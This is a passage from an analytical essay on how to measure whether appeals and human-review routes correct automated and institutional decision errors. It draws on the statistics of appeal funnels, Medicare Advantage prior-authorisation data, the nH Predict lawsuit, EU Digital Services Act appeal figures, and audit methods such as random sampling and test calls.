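American credit law is the most useful for finding false information. It gives Peter a copy of the file and the name of the company behind each entry, and it requires the deletion of any entry that nobody can verify. That rule would greatly help the California packer, because her employer would have to verify who had used the login instead of confirming what the log contained.

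The platform rules entitle the driver to a person who must answer for the decision and correct it. If Peter had the same right, he could send his bank statement to the car lender and ask for the loan. The lender has more reason than the credit bureau to read the statement, because it could gain a customer. An employee could approve him the same afternoon, without waiting for the furniture company to fix its records.

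Rejected job applicants get the least recourse, although hiring software can turn them away from hundreds of employers. Hiring rules could require specific reasons, as credit rules do, and a contact person, as platform-work rules do, but applicants would need both before the employer fills the job. Employers can wait a few days for an applicant's response, as they already do under the background-report rule.

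## Checking whether the route works

If the law gave rejected job applicants reasons and a contact person, a regulator would still have to find out whether employers corrected their mistakes. Employers would probably offer the number of complaints and the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change. Both leave out people who had a good case but never complained.

### The appeals funnel

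In an invented example, an agency refuses 20,000 claims a year, and 10% of those refusals are wrong. Only 1% of the people it refuses appeal, and half of those appeals succeed.

| | 1% appeal | 5% appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals | 100 | 500 |
| Share of errors corrected | 5% | 25% |

With 200 appeals, the agency can truthfully report that 99% of people did not contest its refusals and that its reviewers agree with claimants half the time, even though it has corrected only 100 of its 2,000 errors.

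Better reviewers couldn't do much about that. Even if all 200 appellants had been wrongly refused and the reviewers reversed all of those refusals, the agency would correct only 10% of its errors. If 5% of people appealed and half still won, it would correct 25%.

That comparison depends on who appeals. If the reviewers are always right, 5% of wrongly refused people appeal in the first column, against about 0.6% of everyone else, making them nine times as likely to appeal. The second column assumes that the 800 new appellants have equally good cases. If they were instead a random selection of the people who had not appealed, only about 77 would win. The overturn rate would fall from 50% to 18%, and a manager might conclude that appeals had become frivolous, although the agency would be correcting 9% of its errors instead of 5%.

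The same 200 appeals and 100 successes could also come from a much better agency. If only 1% of its refusals were wrong, those 100 successes would correct half of its errors. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal and *s* the share of appeals that succeed. If the reviewers are always right, the true error rate *e* lies somewhere in this range:

*a* × *s* ≤ *e* ≤ *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*)

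For the agency, the range runs from 0.5% to 99.5%.

### Refusals by Medicare Advantage plans

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's own Medicare insurance for older and disabled people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, has the latest full-year figures. In 2024, insurers refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in whole or in part. Only 11.5% of those refusals were appealed, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

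The insurers changed about 380,000 decisions, or 9% of their refusals. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of the refusals. If those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, insurers should have approved another 2.9 million requests at least in part. The number would be close to zero if almost everyone with a good case appealed, and the overturn rate of 80.7% is compatible with both possibilities.

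Some of the successful appeals may not reflect a mistake by the insurer. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked necessary documents, which the doctor then supplied. The patient still waits in these cases, but a clearer request form might prevent more of these refusals than better reviewers would.

Refusal rates can mislead too. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests, Humana 5.8% and Elevance 4.2%. But UnitedHealth handled about 1.0 request per member, Humana 2.2 and Elevance 3.0, so all three refused roughly 126 to 128 requests per 1,000 members. An insurer can lower its refusal rate by requiring approval requests for treatments it always approves.

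Medicare's own insurance requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. In 2022 people appealed 1.5% of its refusals of medical equipment, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed 19.6% of its refusals of non-emergency ambulance transport, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. Equipment appeals succeeded more often, but they overturned only about 1% of all equipment refusals, while ambulance appeals overturned about 5% of ambulance refusals. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed about equipment. But a low appeal rate doesn't always come with a high success rate. People appealed only 6.6% of refusals of hospital outpatient services, and just 22.2% of those appeals succeeded.

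### The nH Predict lawsuit

The insurers' figures do not separate one kind of treatment from another, so they can't settle the dispute over nH Predict. This program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two dead patients sued in 2023. They allege that the company used the program to deny cover in violation of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

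Optum, UnitedHealth's health-services arm, denies that the program makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called it a guide to the help a patient may need and said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT found internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of their projected length. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the program. If it applied to the average of all stays, they could extend one patient's stay if they shortened another's.

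An overturn rate would not show how often the program led to wrong refusals. An auditor would need to compare the projections with the actual stays and have independent doctors re-examine refusals that nobody appealed.

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth may get some of the records needed for this check. A judge let part of their case proceed in February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In March 2026 the court granted, at least partly, their requests for six of seven categories of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). It also moved the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the two sides were arguing about a late defence to the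 claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### Appeals against online platforms

When a platform removes someone's post or account, the EU's Digital Services Act lets them complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

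*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog post by Maynard that adds up the platforms' own reports, gives a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025. Rates for individual platforms ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

To judge how often a platform was wrong, we also need to know how many decisions it made, which is hard to establish. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but had entered only 169 million of them in the EU's public database. YouTube reported 30 million such actions against users' content and entered 170,000. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, equal to about 2.8% of the actions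 it reported and 4.2% of those it entered in the database. Both percentages are rough, since some complaints concern other kinds of decision.

The European Commission introduced a common format partly so that outsiders could make such comparisons, as its *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* explains. Trujillo and colleagues found inconsistencies at all eight platforms they studied.

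Platforms can also affect who complains. The Act lets them stop processing complaints from people who often file clearly unfounded ones, and Maynard counts 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in the same six months. Many of these may have been justified, but a platform that suspends people too readily will receive fewer complaints, which will make its record look better.

The independent bodies received only 14,989 disputes in that half-year, and 85.5% of the ones they decided went against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests why that figure is so high. In 72% of the 10,285 decisions the Centre made in the year to March 2026, the platform did not provide the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Platforms lost 88% of all the Centre's decisions, but only 59% of those in which it examined the content. Most of the disputes it examined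 came from people who wanted someone else's post taken down. Platforms lost 52% of the ones from people who wanted their own post back.

People who had lost a whole account fared worst. The Centre accepted more than 5,000 of their disputes but could examine fewer than 150, and it disagreed with the platform in 35% of those it examined. That rate covers only cases in which the platform was able and willing to provide the content. If platforms find the evidence more easily when a user clearly broke the rules, 35% underestimates how often the Centre would have disagreed in the rest.

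Winning a dispute may not change anything either, because the Centre's decisions are not binding. The Centre issued more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

The Turkish press article *ACE, ilk şikayette kaldırılmayan içeriklerin yüzde 74'ünü itirazla kaldırttı* gives the Centre's later figures, for the year to September 2026. The Centre disagreed with 74% of about 5,000 decisions to leave content up, compared with 63% in the earlier report. Some of the rise comes from a change in the mix of cases. The Centre decided 1,098 disputes about scams, up from 45 in the earlier period, and it finds against the platform in most of them.

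Meta's reversal rates may soon change for another reason. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not properly explain their case or send evidence. Meta denied breaking the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Punto Informatico's *DSA* reports that Meta has since promised to add a text box and allow up to three attachments within four months. If Meta then reverses more decisions, that could be because its reviewers have more evidence, not because its software makes more mistakes. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers unjustified account suspensions an unsolved problem despite these promises.

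### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs figures that include the people who gave up. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights wanted organisations to report publicly on how their human fallback works, and these seven measures would cover most of it:

- time to a person, from the first prompt or message until someone who can open a dispute answers, with the slowest tenth of waits as well as the median
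- abandonment, as the share of people who leave without a result, and the step at which they left
- repeat contacts about the same problem within 30 days, through any channel
- appeals and successful appeals by group, for example by language, disability, age or district
- minutes per review, next to the length of the file and the documents the reviewer opened
- time to remedy, from the first complaint until the money arrives or the last wrong record is gone, with the share of rulings nobody has carried out
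- the error rate in a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed

Breaking appeals down by group can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the totals. Suppose the agency in the funnel refuses 10,000 English speakers and 10,000 people who need an interpreter, with 1,000 wrong refusals in each group. The English speakers file 160 appeals and win 80, while the others file 40 and win 20. The agency therefore corrects 8% of its errors for English speakers and 2% for people who need an interpreter. The reviewers seem even-handed, since both groups win half their appeals, so the gap is probably due to the agency's letters or phone line.

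An auditor should also be suspicious of a single accuracy figure for the software. According to Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its moderation of users' content, but a recall (the share of rule-breaking content the software finds) of 0.15%. Unless YouTube reported these figures incorrectly, its software missed nearly all the rule-breaking content. This can happen when rule-breaking is rare, because software that approves everything is still right about all the harmless posts.

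### A random sample of 400

Nobody appealed 19,800 of the agency's 20,000 refusals. An auditor picks 400 of them at random and has independent staff decide each one again. If 40 turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%. For a sample of *n* cases with a share *p* wrong, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.029

The estimate is therefore accurate to within about 3 percentage points, meaning that a range calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. Between 7% and 13% of the refusals were probably wrong, or roughly 1,400 to 2,600 people. That range is wide, but much narrower than 0.5% to 99.5%.

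The margin of error hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so a sample of 400 would work about as well for the 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody appealed. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and comparing groups takes even more. If only 40 of the 400 people need an interpreter, the margin for them is about 9 points. Even if a sample of 400 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.75%, or 27,000 of those 3.6 million refusals.

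How the staff check each case matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Joan's file looked correct, so they can't rely on the file alone. They have to contact the claimant and, where the facts are in dispute, the employer. If 100 of the 400 people don't answer, and 30 of the other 300 cases are wrong, the error rate among those who answered is 10%, but the rate in the whole sample could be anything from 7.5% to 32.5%. Calling again in the evening or visiting would improve the estimate more than adding names to the sample. The checkers will also miss some errors. If they find only 60% of them, a true rate of 10% will appear as 6%.

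Reviewing the sample of 400 cases costs $12,000, at an hour per case and $30 an hour. The agency also finds 40 wrong refusals that it can correct immediately, and their causes may help it find many more.

### Test calls

An auditor can test whether someone like Joan can get through on the phone by having people call with scripted problems, much as shops use mystery shoppers. The auditor can't learn this from a sample of decisions. The agency sets up fictitious records so that callers can pass the identity check and corrections don't affect real people. The phone staff should not know which records are fictitious.

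Easy questions would test only the part that already works. Better scripts use problems that the menu's designers are likely to have missed:

- another person's wages are on the caller's record
- the caller fails the identity check because the record is wrong
- the letter went to an old address and the deadline has passed
- a daughter calls for her father, who is in hospital
- the caller uses a relay service and needs more time at each prompt

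Before the calls, the auditor decides what should happen for each script. In Joan's case, the employee who answers should open a dispute that reaches someone who can correct the record. The auditor notes how far each call gets. Suppose callers use each of the five scripts 20 times, at different hours, and 85 of the 100 calls reach a person, 50 lead to a dispute and 20 end with a corrected record. A manager who counts only answered calls would report a success rate of 85%, even though only 20% of calls led to a correction.

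Twenty calls are too few to show that one script does slightly better than another, but if all 20 fail, the route for that problem is almost certainly broken. Senator Warren's office made 50 calls to Social Security, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, apart from any doubts about her motives. A hundred 12-minute calls take 20 hours of staff time away from real callers, so an auditor shouldn't make them all on one busy day.

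Software can run thousands of test conversations with a chatbot at little cost. The auditor should repeat each script in different words, because a language model may handle one version correctly and fail on another. These tests end when the chatbot transfers the conversation to a person, so people still have to make some of the test calls.

### When a measure becomes a target

Once managers know which figures an auditor reads, they may improve the figures without improving the service. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy. If STAT's report is right, UnitedHealth's 1% goal similarly turned a projection into a target for staff.

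KFF mentions bills in Congress that would penalise insurers when reviewers overturn their refusals too often. An insurer that loses 80 of every 100 appeals could bring that down to 50% by rejecting 30 good appeals. It could also phone the 60 patients with the clearest cases and approve their treatment before anyone registers an appeal, leaving 40 appeals, of which 20 succeed. Both methods produce the same overturn rate, but the first leaves 30 patients without treatment they should have had, while the second gets 60 patients treated sooner.

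This is a good reason not to attach bonuses or fines to any one figure, but a weaker reason not to publish the figures. Managers will watch some number anyway, and without these measures it may well be containment, which rises when people give up.

Some measures are harder to manipulate than others. An agency can shorten the recorded wait by having someone pick up the phone and put the caller back on hold, but repeat contacts will then probably rise, so an auditor should compare the two figures. The agency can't prepare for a random sample if the auditor draws it after the decisions are final, and it can't coach staff for test calls if the scripts change every time. It could still define an error as a decision that doesn't match the file, which would make Joan's refusal correct, so somebody outside the agency should write the definition.

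### Warning signs

| What the figure looks like | What it may mean | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints fall by half after a new letter or website | The agency makes fewer errors, or people can't find out how to complain | Sample decisions nobody appealed; ask test readers to find the deadline and the number |
| Few people appeal and most of them win | Many others with good cases stay away | Call a random group of people who did not appeal and ask why |
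| Hardly any appeals succeed | First decisions are good, or reviewers confirm whatever they see | Put cases with known errors in the reviewers' queue |
| The average wait is short but many callers hang up | The average leaves out the people who waited longest | Add the waiting time of callers who left; make test calls |
| Containment is high and so are repeat contacts | The bot ends conversations without solving the problem | Follow 200 of those contacts through to a result |
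| One group appeals far less than others | Its members have fewer errors, or the letters and phone line fail them | Compare error rates by group in a large enough sample |
| Long and short files take the same time to review | Reviewers work to a quota or leave files open | Compare the minutes with the pages they opened |
| Most disputes end by default or as "withdrawn" | Nobody examined them | Read a sample of the closed cases and call the people involved |
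| The agency marks every reversal as complete | Staff entered the ruling, but the money or the correction never arrived | Trace 50 reversals to the bank account and to every copy of the record |
| The software is 99% accurate | Errors are rare, or the cases it should find are rare and it misses them | Ask how many of its flags are right and how many real cases it finds |
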